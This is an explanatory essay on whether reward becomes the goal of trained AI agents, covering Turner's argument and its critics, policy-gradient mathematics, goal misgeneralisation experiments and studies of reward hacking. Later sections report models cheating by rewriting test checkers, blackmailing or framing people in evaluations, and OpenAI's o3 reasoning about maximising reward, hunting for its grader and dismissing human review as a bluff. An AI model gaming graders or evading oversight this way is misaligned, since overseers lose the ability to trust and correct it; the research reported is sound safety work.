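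The comparison isn't exact, because training changes the weights of one network directly, while a breeder can only choose among existing dogs. Also, some systems do receive reward, such as decision transformers, which take a target amount of reward as part of their input.

Ringer suggests rewriting claims about AI without the word "reward" to see whether they still hold. The claim "Models will deceive people to get more reward" then becomes two claims. The first is that people mistakenly approve of some deceptive answers, and training makes such answers more likely. The second is that training gives the model a goal of its own that tends to correlate with approval, and the model deceives people to achieve that goal. A larger reward for approved answers could make deception more common in both cases, but the model would have a motive to deceive only in the second.

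### What the gradient strengthens

Turner later corrected the second step of his argument. He originally described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. In November 2022, he noted that this isn't true of policy gradients in general, and he revised the essay to describe reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

A simple version of the robot shows the difference. Suppose its log-odds of grabbing are a weighted sum of three signals:

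$$z = w_{\text{rubbish}}\,x_{\text{rubbish}} + w_{\text{wall}}\,x_{\text{wall}} + w_{\text{reward}}\,x_{\text{reward}}$$

Each x is 1 when a signal is active and 0 when it isn't. The signals are rubbish in view, a blue wall in view, and an expectation of reward. After a grab with advantage A, the policy-gradient update to each weight is

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,A\,(1-p)\,x_i$$

where p is the probability of grabbing. What matters for each weight is whether its signal was active. A signal that was active but had no effect on the grab, because its weight was zero, gains as much as the signal that caused the grab.

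If the robot sees rubbish only in a blue room, the weight on the wall grows as fast as the weight on the rubbish. If it also spends time in blue rooms without rubbish, where grabbing earns less than waiting, each grab there lowers the weight on the wall, and the rubbish gradually becomes the main influence on whether the robot grabs.

Turner uses a blue wall differently, to explain why he sees no reason to single out reward. He considers why a young agent wouldn't start out thinking "putting rubbish away will lead to reward", and replies that it might as well think "putting rubbish away will lead to the wall being blue". But the formula shows that an expectation of reward can gain strength without causing any actions. It only has to be active when rewarded actions happen, and in a network that has already learned about reward, it might often be active.

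### The limits Turner set

In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and Proximal Policy Optimization, which don't use a separate model of the world to predict what actions will lead to. He thinks his point that rewards don't express the goodness of outcomes applies more widely, to any algorithm that uses reward to calculate local updates.

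He also expected generally intelligent agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value. The best evidence he knows of is people, some of whom value reward itself strongly and many of whom value it a little. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

The most important limit today concerns language models, which developers pretrain to predict text before applying reinforcement learning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this combination. One of his arguments was that reward-seeking would have to form early, when the agent knew nothing about reward. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he withdraws that argument because a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning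 begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

### Reward size and the strength of a value

In the robot's update, the size of the reward enters only through the advantage A, which multiplies the change to every active signal equally. Suppose each rewarded grab adds 0.01 times the reward to the weight of every active signal, and the steps are small enough that p hardly changes. After 100 rewarded grabs, all with rubbish in view, the weights have grown as follows:

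| Reward per grab | Grabs during which the robot expected reward | Gain for rubbish | Gain for expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Doubling the reward doubles both gains, so rubbish still gains 20 times as much as expected reward. That ratio changes if the expectation of reward becomes more common.

In plain policy-gradient training with small steps, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as ten times as much training, whatever the size of the network. Training passes through the same series of networks, only faster. If the network would respond to blue walls early in the series and to rubbish later, larger rewards make this change happen sooner, but they don't produce a network that wants rubbish more than any network in the original series. This equivalence can fail if the steps are very large, if there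 is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, or if only one of several rewards is changed.

On this view, the strength of a value depends mainly on which computations were active when rewards arrived, how consistently training strengthened them, and what the network had already learned. As an example of the last factor, Turner suggests that if a bear frightens an animal that already runs from wolves, the animal can easily learn to run from all large furry animals, because the new lesson builds on concepts it already has.

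In the discussion of the 2022 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that better reward functions are still among the few good tools for shaping how an agent thinks. One of his examples was amplification, which in alignment research usually means giving human judges help from AI systems. Turner replied that he had little idea how to change a reward function to improve the agent's thinking, and that even if an "amplified" reward did so, he wouldn't know how to tell. They were discussing better-informed rewards, not larger ones, but if nobody can say how a more accurate reward affects a model's values, a developer who only multiplies the reward by ten has even less basis for predicting the effect.

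In a discussion of how to train an AI that values diamonds, Turner was more willing to predict the effect of reward accuracy. He imagined people watching an agent between 50 and 1,000 times and rewarding it for approaching a diamond. He expected a fairly smooth relationship between how accurately they labelled the agent's behaviour and how strongly it came to value diamonds. He thought a few accidental rewards would do little harm, but that if the labels were poor enough, the value might be too weak to affect the agent's planning or might not form at all.

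John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was more worried about mistakes that follow a pattern. If the people labelling the objects always mistake a certain kind of glass for diamond, a computation that detects "what people call diamond" fits the rewards better than one that detects diamonds. Wentworth suggested the better-fitting computation could become exponentially stronger, though he later said his argument didn't depend on this exact relationship.

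If strength did grow exponentially, the size of the reward would matter a great deal. Suppose two computations start equally strong. One copies people's labels, including their mistakes, and matches all 1,000. The other detects diamonds and matches 980. If each match multiplies a computation's strength by e<sup>0.1R</sup>, where R is the reward, then the first ends up about 7 times as strong as the second with a reward of 1, and about 485 million times as strong with a reward of 10.

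### Whether training favours reward-seekers

Most of Turner's critics accept his description of the update. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote a 2019 paper on the goals that trained systems learn, said that the paper already relied on that description, and that whether to call reward an "objective" is a question of terminology. Turner and his critics disagree mainly about what kind of agent training produces.

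Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that gradient descent should select for reward-seeking over time. He reasoned that if an agent understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by simply trying to complete the task.

Turner replies that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people whose goal is to maximise it. Turner also argues that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

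Christiano finds the comparison with evolution weak, partly because people have a fairly strong desire for successful descendants. He also doubts that reward and the task ever match perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden adds that a model trained on human feedback may almost always be able to earn slightly more reward by working out which answer people will score highest.

This objection is strong, but it concerns the differences between the reward and the task. Suppose correct code gets a reward of 1, and a grader adds up to 0.2 for code that looks impressive. An approach that aims only at correctness gets 1.1 on average, and one that aims at a high score gets 1.2. In plain policy-gradient training, the push towards the second approach is proportional to the gap of 0.1. Raising the reward for correct code to 10 leaves the gap unchanged, because both approaches get the extra 9. Raising the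 grader's bonus, or multiplying both rewards by ten, widens the gap.

For the same reason, a model learns to track the size of rewards only if doing so gets it more reward. A reader of Turner's 2025 essay wondered whether models stop short of maximising reward because coding tasks are usually graded pass or fail, and whether rewards on a continuous scale would teach them to maximise it. When every success gets a reward of 1, a model gains nothing by tracking reward size. If training offered a choice between tasks with rewards of 1 and 10, and the model could distinguish them, tracking the size would get it more reward.

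### Rewards that the agent never collects

According to some theorems, reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems rely on unrealistic conditions, such as the agent trying every action. If they applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and a reward it never collects has no effect on it, however large the reward is.

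An agent might even deliberately avoid a large reward. Turner describes an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and then enters a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and so collect fewer raspberries, it may stay away. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns from reward, compares this to people who avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted.

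Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the update should also be able to predict the reward, and would take the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do so. Turner answered that people recognised and avoided vices long before they knew the brain has reward circuits. He had only meant to describe a situation in which an agent avoids a large reward, and he wasn't sure how often it would arise.

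Christiano doubts that incomplete exploration offers much protection in ordinary training. If reward and the task differ slightly in every episode, the agent meets those differences without having to discover a distant blueberry. Finnveden makes a similar distinction. Avoidance could work if reward almost always matches the task and differs from it only in rare, extreme cases, such as when the agent could seize control of its own reward. It is much less plausible when small mismatches are everywhere. A reward of any size therefore has no effect if the agent can foresee and avoid it, but many small rewards that it can't avoid may have a large effect.

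### Agents that do represent reward

Turner's restriction to model-free methods leaves out agents that plan. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible moves and prefers those it estimates are most likely to lead to a win, which earned reward in training. The size of a reward can matter when such an agent makes a choice. If it predicts a reward of 10 for one option and 1 for another, it takes the first. But it relies on its own estimate, and if that is wrong, it will pursue something other than the reward its developers set.

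Model-free training can also produce a policy that responds to reward while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the rewards sometimes swap. A network that receives no information about its earlier choices learns to prefer one lever and needs many weight updates to change, but one that receives its past choices and rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few zeros, with no change to its weights.

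This second network uses reward as evidence of which lever is rewarded. A larger reward wouldn't necessarily make it try harder, since nothing in its training made the reward's size useful. But the network shows that the training method alone doesn't determine how the policy will treat reward. The same uncertainty applies to language models, which learn from text written by people who plan, compare rewards and work for them.

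### Selection among cognitive patterns

Mallen tries to bring these positions together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025. A cognitive pattern gains influence over a model's actions if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Its influence also depends on how likely it was to form. Mallen compares this to Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with a prior (an initial estimate of how likely each hypothesis is) and updates it on evidence.

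One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. Some of the tests contain mistakes, so the agent earns the most reward by passing those too. Several quite different motivations would lead it to do this:

- A reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current task.
- A schemer wants something in the long term, such as power, and earns high rewards so that training preserves it and developers deploy it.
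- A mixture of narrow motivations, each active in its own contexts, might include wanting to pass every test and wanting to please the grader.

A skilled enough model would write the same code in training with any of the three motivations, and would receive the same reward. Multiplying that reward by ten gives none of the motivations an advantage. Mallen notes that strengthening the rewarded actions increases the influence of every pattern that favoured them. A larger reward can therefore give all three motivations more influence without determining which one the model ends up with.

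A model that simply does what its developers intended earns less than these three, because it refuses to write wrong code for the faulty tests. Here the size of the reward can matter, as the formula for training with a KL penalty shows. Take the earlier task, in which aiming at correct code earns 1.1 and aiming at a high score earns 1.2. Suppose the two approaches always give different answers, the reference model aims at a high score 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. If training keeps the rewards on their original scale, the best policy is as follows:

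| Rewards | Aiming at correct code earns | Aiming at a high score earns | How often the best policy aims at a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7% |
| Ten times the reward for correct code | 10.1 | 10.2 | 2.7% |
| Ten times every reward | 11 | 12 | 99.6% |

Multiplying every reward by ten makes the model much more determined to get a high score and much less likely to aim at correct code, so the larger rewards make it care less about the task.

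In practice, the prior can still dominate. Mallen points out that many current language models probably finish training without trying some tricks that would have earned them more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. Other considerations favour different motivations. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of narrow ones, but narrow habits are faster to act on. Many more long-term goals would lead a model to scheme than to seek reward. None of these considerations involves the size of the reward.

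In the model, narrow habits work badly in a new training environment, and training there will strengthen more general motivations if the agent can already tell which actions would earn more reward. Mallen adds that developers might use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motivation for each could be enough. How broad a motivation becomes would then depend on the variety of the training tasks, and a larger reward for the same tasks would not broaden it.

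In a clarification published in May 2026, Mallen explains why a model's motivation matters even when different motivations produce the same behaviour in training. A model that cheats on tests only because of a narrow habit is unlikely to invent new ways of cheating after training, whereas a capable reward-seeker would have a reason to look for them.

The clarification also names reflection as a major omission and says it might be the main cause of AI motivations. A model that can think about its own goals might revise them for reasons unrelated to its rewards. Mallen expects cultural processes to matter too, once many copies of a model can share memories and influence one another over long periods. Developers also select models by testing them and retraining those that behave badly, so reward alone does not determine which patterns survive.

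Another omission is the order in which a model learns. Mallen gives the example of a model that tries a forbidden trick early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. In a case like this, the size of a reward could affect which motivation forms, because a model given a smaller early penalty might keep trying long enough to find the subtler version.

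## Experiments in which the same reward produces different goals

A coding agent could write the same code and earn the same reward whether it wanted to pass tests, please a grader or gain power later. Its developers can tell these motives apart only in situations where the motives lead to different actions. Several research teams have created such situations, first for small game-playing agents and then for language models. They kept the reward the same, changed another part of the training, and recorded what the agents did in new situations.

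The results bear on the third premise, that a strong tendency to do a task is a motivation towards the task, and the fourth, that its strength carries over to new situations. The researchers could test whether a reward determines an agent's goal, but not whether a larger reward makes an agent more strongly pursue whatever goal it has, because they did not vary the size of the reward.

### A coin worth 10

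The best-known case comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and there were no other rewards or penalties. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

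The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that earned reward in training but was not the intended one.

In training, the agent earned 10 per level whether its goal was to get the coin or to run to the right. If the coin had been worth 100, it would have earned 100 with either goal, so the larger reward would not have favoured one over the other. The training also normalised rewards, which would have removed most of the increase.

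When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and adding more such levels reduced this further. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward in that training, or 0.2 per level on average, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents pursued.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of the system that predicts reward during training. It predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not noticeably change its predictions. The researchers then made the wall at the end passable. Predicted reward peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the agent was heading for neither the coin nor the place where predicted reward was highest.

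In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys, which had never earned a reward in themselves.

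### The same training with a different random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the preference was partly due to chance. They trained 100 agents in a simpler version of the maze, with a reward of 10 for reaching the yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that set their starting weights and the mazes they trained in. The researchers then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes.

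Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and still moved through the mazes efficiently. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents went for the line and others for the gem.

The explanation is that the agents receive images as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green grid will respond to a green line but may miss a red one. On a plain black background, about half the agents preferred a red line and the rest preferred a green one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line.

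In a larger group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape. Still, every run used the same reward, and changing the random seed was enough to change what some agents pursued.

### What 298 maze agents preferred

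Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect of training history in much more detail in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the attempt. Every other step gave a reward of -0.1, and the attempt ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object.

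Each goal combined one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which made 12 possible goals. Every agent trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. In some training runs, the mazes also contained a second object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in total.

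The researchers tested every agent on pairs of objects, including green objects and two new shapes that had never been goals. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

The agents mostly had consistent preferences between such objects, although training had not required this. Brown and Young used the noisy-choice model described earlier to give each object a score for each agent. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of cases, excluding pairs that were nearly tied, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

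The preferences depended on the agent's whole history:

| Goals in training | What the agent pursued in tests |
|---|---|
| Red cross | Crosses much more than red objects |
| Red diamond | Red objects strongly, diamonds only weakly |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | Crosses, but also blue objects and diamonds |
| Red diamond, then red cross | Red objects strongly, crosses far less than after training on red crosses alone |

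Three of these four agents finished their training on red crosses, with the same reward for reaching one, but ended up with different preferences. Shape generally influenced preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Agents whose goals had included a wider variety of features pursued more kinds of object.

Reversing the order of two goals could change an agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but otherwise made little difference. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so chance may explain some differences between individual agents. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this.

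### A model of how the preferences form

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young built a simplified model of training, called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. These determine a value v for every object, which is also the log-odds that the agent goes to it instead of doing nothing. If p is the probability of going to the goal, the simulated training adjusts the ten numbers to increase

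$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term is the average reward, since reaching the goal earns 1. The model leaves out the cost of each step. The second term is an entropy bonus, which is highest when p is 50%, and τ sets how much it counts. A small increase in p changes J at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = 1 + \tau\log\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 - \tau v$$

This is positive when v is below 1/τ and negative when v is above it. Simulated training therefore moves the value of the goal towards 1/τ, where it settles given enough steps.

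Brown and Young fitted τ to the agents' behaviour and got 0.698. With that τ, the value of a goal settles at 1.43, at which the agent pursues it 81% of the time. So τ summarises how reliably the agents reached their goals, and it differs from the weight of the entropy bonus used to train them, which was 0.01.

The model also uses a table of how strongly each feature responds to training and how much training on one feature affects another. Including τ and a common starting value, it has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a prediction that every outcome is equally likely. A version that left out the first of two goals had a much larger error, 0.204. A version that included both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153, so order explained only a little of the variation overall.

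The model explains why an agent trained on red diamonds learns so little about crosses afterwards. Training raises the values of a goal's features only until the goal as a whole is worth 1.43. If red already has a high value, less remains for the cross to gain. With the fitted numbers, all values starting at zero and training run to the end, the results are:

| Goals in training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of a red cross |
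|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 1.43 |

In mazes with red crosses, these two agents would be equally reliable and earn the same reward. They would tend to make opposite choices if offered a blue cross or a red ring. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that researchers later add to the light. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of such learning.

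### What the model implies about a larger reward

Every agent in the experiment earned 1 for reaching its goal. Brown and Young did not vary this number, but their model can be extended to a reward of any size R. The average reward becomes Rp, so the rate of change becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = R - \tau v$$

and training now stops at v = R/τ. This is the same result as for a policy trained with an entropy bonus of fixed weight, where the log-odds settle at R/β.

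For an agent trained only on red crosses, again starting from zero, the fitted numbers give:

| Reward for the goal | Value of a red cross | Value of a blue cross | Value of a red diamond | Blue cross chosen over red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.87 | 1.79 | 0.83 | 72% |
| 10 | 14.33 | 8.97 | 4.17 | 99% |

Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies every value by ten. The agent becomes more reliable, even in situations it never met in training, which partly supports the common intuition. But the larger reward strengthens the agent's pursuit of the wrong objects as much as the right one. A blue cross, which was never rewarded, has 63% of the goal's value in every row. Lowering the sampling temperature would have the same effect on the agent's choices.

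The result is different if only one of two goals gets a larger reward. If an agent trains on red diamonds with a reward of 1, then on red crosses with a reward of 10, the cross ends up with a value of 9.0 and red with 5.3. The cross is worth more than red, as it was for the agent that trained only on red crosses. The larger reward in the second stage mostly overrides the effect of the first stage.

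These predictions assume that τ stays at 0.698 when the reward changes, and nobody has tested that. If the training software rescales advantages, as many versions of Proximal Policy Optimization do, agents trained with a reward of 10 might behave like the original ones. The best-fitting τ would then be 6.98, and R/τ would still be 1.43. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with rewards of 1, 2 and 10, scaling the penalty for each step in proportion.

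### The same reward under a different instruction

Language models begin reinforcement learning with associations from earlier training on text. A developer can therefore change what a model learns from a rewarded action by changing the instructions given before that action.

Inoculation prompting makes use of this. Developers tell the model during training to do what they don't want it to learn, then remove the instruction once training ends. Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one of them by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, introduced the method for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples and receives no reward.

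In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test the model could see. During training, they told the model to write code that worked only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a ban on one programming language, worked much worse.

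In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the method in reinforcement learning. They trained Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass the tests only by cheating, for example by making the program exit before they ran, and its prompt included hints on how to cheat. Earning a reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time.

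The researchers then looked for bad behaviour outside programming. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a human colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to cheat under ordinary instructions behaved worse than models trained where cheating was impossible. Other models received the same reward for the same cheating, but their instructions described it as acceptable. Their misbehaviour scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

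Inoculation prevented fairly little harm in this case. Excluding the blackmail test, the average misbehaviour score of models trained without inoculation rose from 0.265 before training to 0.298 afterward. Jose and Stastny note that another team, working with different models, found no measurable benefit from the method.

An instruction could limit what a model learns. Suppose the model's general tendency to cheat has log-odds of −3, and the instruction adds 6. The model then cheats 5% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. Training continues until the log-odds reach 5, when the model cheats 99.3% of the time.

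If the instruction is absent during training, the general tendency has to rise by 8, and the model still cheats 99.3% of the time afterwards. If the instruction is present, a total rise of 2 is enough, and half of it goes to the general tendency because policy-gradient training strengthens all active signals equally, as in the robot example. The tendency ends at −2, so the model cheats 12% of the time without the instruction. A larger reward would bring training to the same point sooner but not change how the rise is divided.

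If this account is right, the instructions that produce the most cheating before training should protect the model best. Wichers and colleagues found this relationship in four comparisons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the account is incomplete, because before training their 7-billion-parameter model didn't cheat in response to any of the instructions, and some of the instructions still protected it.

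Inoculation also has practical limits. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made the instruction much less effective. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the unwanted behaviour can still appear in response to unrelated prompts.

### The same reward after different earlier training

Jose and Stastny had hoped to protect a model in advance, without changing the instructions during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. Afterwards, the model spoke more favourably of cheating when questioned and defended this view in debate. It then went through the same reinforcement learning as the others, with ordinary instructions.

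The documents made the misbehaviour worse. With the blackmail test excluded, learning to cheat raised this model's misbehaviour score from 0.298 to 0.432, about four times the increase in models that hadn't read the documents. Both kinds of model received the same rewards and ended up cheating almost all the time. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents, despite their positive tone, strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

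A second set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an action is right. After the same reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements significantly more often. Neither training on the documents nor learning to cheat produced this shift on its own.

The timing of the changes also fits the mathematics of training. Once a model cheated on every attempt, its advantages were close to zero and its weights stopped changing. The model that had read the first set of documents kept receiving rewards after this point, but its misbehaviour score stayed level.

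Earlier training can also determine how a model earns its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a program that checked the answer. A model could pass the check by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files, and it earned the same reward either way. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

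The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After the same reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model that had previously solved the puzzles honestly cheated 96% of the time. It cheated almost entirely by rewriting the checking program. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without the examples instead changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

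To check that the cheating examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues trained smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples. The reward was the same throughout, but in one 3-billion-parameter model, cheating levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% did.

### Rewards given at random

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems and assigned rewards at random, regardless of the quality of the answers.

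In theory, such rewards should have no effect on average, because their covariance with the gradient term is zero. But each update still changes the weights, and over a limited number of updates these changes may not cancel out.

Mao and colleagues used two versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its original training on text. The later version had seen slightly more text, from a new mixture with more high-quality and task-focused material. Each version produced a set of answers, and both versions then trained on both sets, with identical random rewards. The researchers repeated each combination 16 times:

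| Answers came from | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (percentage points) | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from exactly the same answers and rewards. Its average gain of 4.5 points from the earlier version's answers came almost entirely from the run that reached 80%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. One would expect this if random updates occasionally brought out an ability the model already had.

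The prompt mattered too. In another test, the researchers replaced the arithmetic questions with random strings of tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Starting points also made a large difference when the rewards were accurate. Two versions of the model each solved 3.5% of problems at first. With the same reward for correct answers, they reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

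Mao and colleagues measured accuracy, not goals, so they did not test whether a model that improved would give anything up to get a right answer. Still, their results weaken the case for a link between how much a reward changes a model and what the model comes to want. In plain policy-gradient training, multiplying random rewards by ten would make every update ten times as large. The model's behaviour could change much more, even though the rewards favoured no answer over any other.

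## Models that reason about their own reward

The agents and models in these experiments could all have learned their behavior without knowing they were being scored. A model that does know can choose an action because of the reward it expects, and for a model that seeks reward in this way, a larger reward could be a stronger incentive.

### Expected reward and effort

A reward-seeker that also wants to finish quickly would weigh the reward against the effort, like the earlier agent that lost 0.1 points per step. A larger reward would then make it keep trying for longer before giving up.

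How long a model that reasons about its own reward works before giving up depends on the reward it believes success will earn, regardless of the reward used in training. Two copies of the same model would work for different lengths of time if one were told that success earns 1 point and the other that it earns 10. A model trained with rewards of 10 would give up sooner if it came to believe that success earned only 1.

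Even when a model reasons about its own reward, the size of the reward matters only relative to the other things the model values. A model that wanted only reward would have nothing to weigh against it, so a bonus of 0.01 would be as good a reason to keep trying as a bonus of 100.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes, as a safety measure, that developers guarantee a model nearly the full reward for every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. In theory, a model that cares only about reward would work as hard for a small bonus as for a large one. A model with mixed motives might work less hard. For example, if it also wants to be efficient, it could give up after its code fails the tests for the tenth time, when a larger bonus would have kept it going.

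Suppose a reward-seeker succeeds half the time if it works honestly. If it cheats, it succeeds unless the developers catch it, which happens 5% of the time and leaves it with nothing. Its expected rewards are:

| What the developers pay | Honest work | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 100 for success | 50 | 95 |
| 1 unless caught, plus 0.02 for success | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Making the reward a hundred times larger doesn't change whether the model chooses to cheat, but guaranteeing most of the reward does, because the model then has more to lose by cheating than it can gain.

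### What o3 wrote about its reward

Some of the best evidence that models reason this way comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research on training models not to scheme included examples of o3 reasoning about reward. In March 2026, OpenAI followed it with *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a closer study of versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

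In one test, the model filled in a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then had to give a copy to a safety board that would refuse the upgrades if the model's answers seemed too power-seeking. It wrote that it had to decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward", and later, "we only care about grade for this conversation". In other tests, it considered whether hidden checks would catch it breaking a rule.

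Reasoning about reward became more common as training went on, even in a test where the model's reasoning didn't get longer. The model also searched more often for the program it assumed was grading it. Later safety training reduced the share of attempts with this kind of reasoning from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible programming task. OpenAI could not tell whether the large drop meant the model had better motives or had stopped writing these thoughts down.

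*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of the same model. The user asks for one kind of number, odd or even, while a field in the prompt indicates that the other kind earns reward. Late in training, the model often followed the field. It did the same when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the word's meaning and not to just any hint. Even when warned that a human would review its reasoning, it sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff and followed the field.

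According to the post, nobody can tell whether this model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The difference affects whether the size of a reward matters to the model. A model that wanted high scores only so that developers wouldn't retrain it would care whether its score was good enough, but wouldn't value ten times the points for the same success any more highly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

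Written reasoning can mislead, since a model may mention reward without acting on it, or act on it without mentioning it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about their grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. This resembles the test in which experimenters made animals dislike a food and then returned them to the lever.

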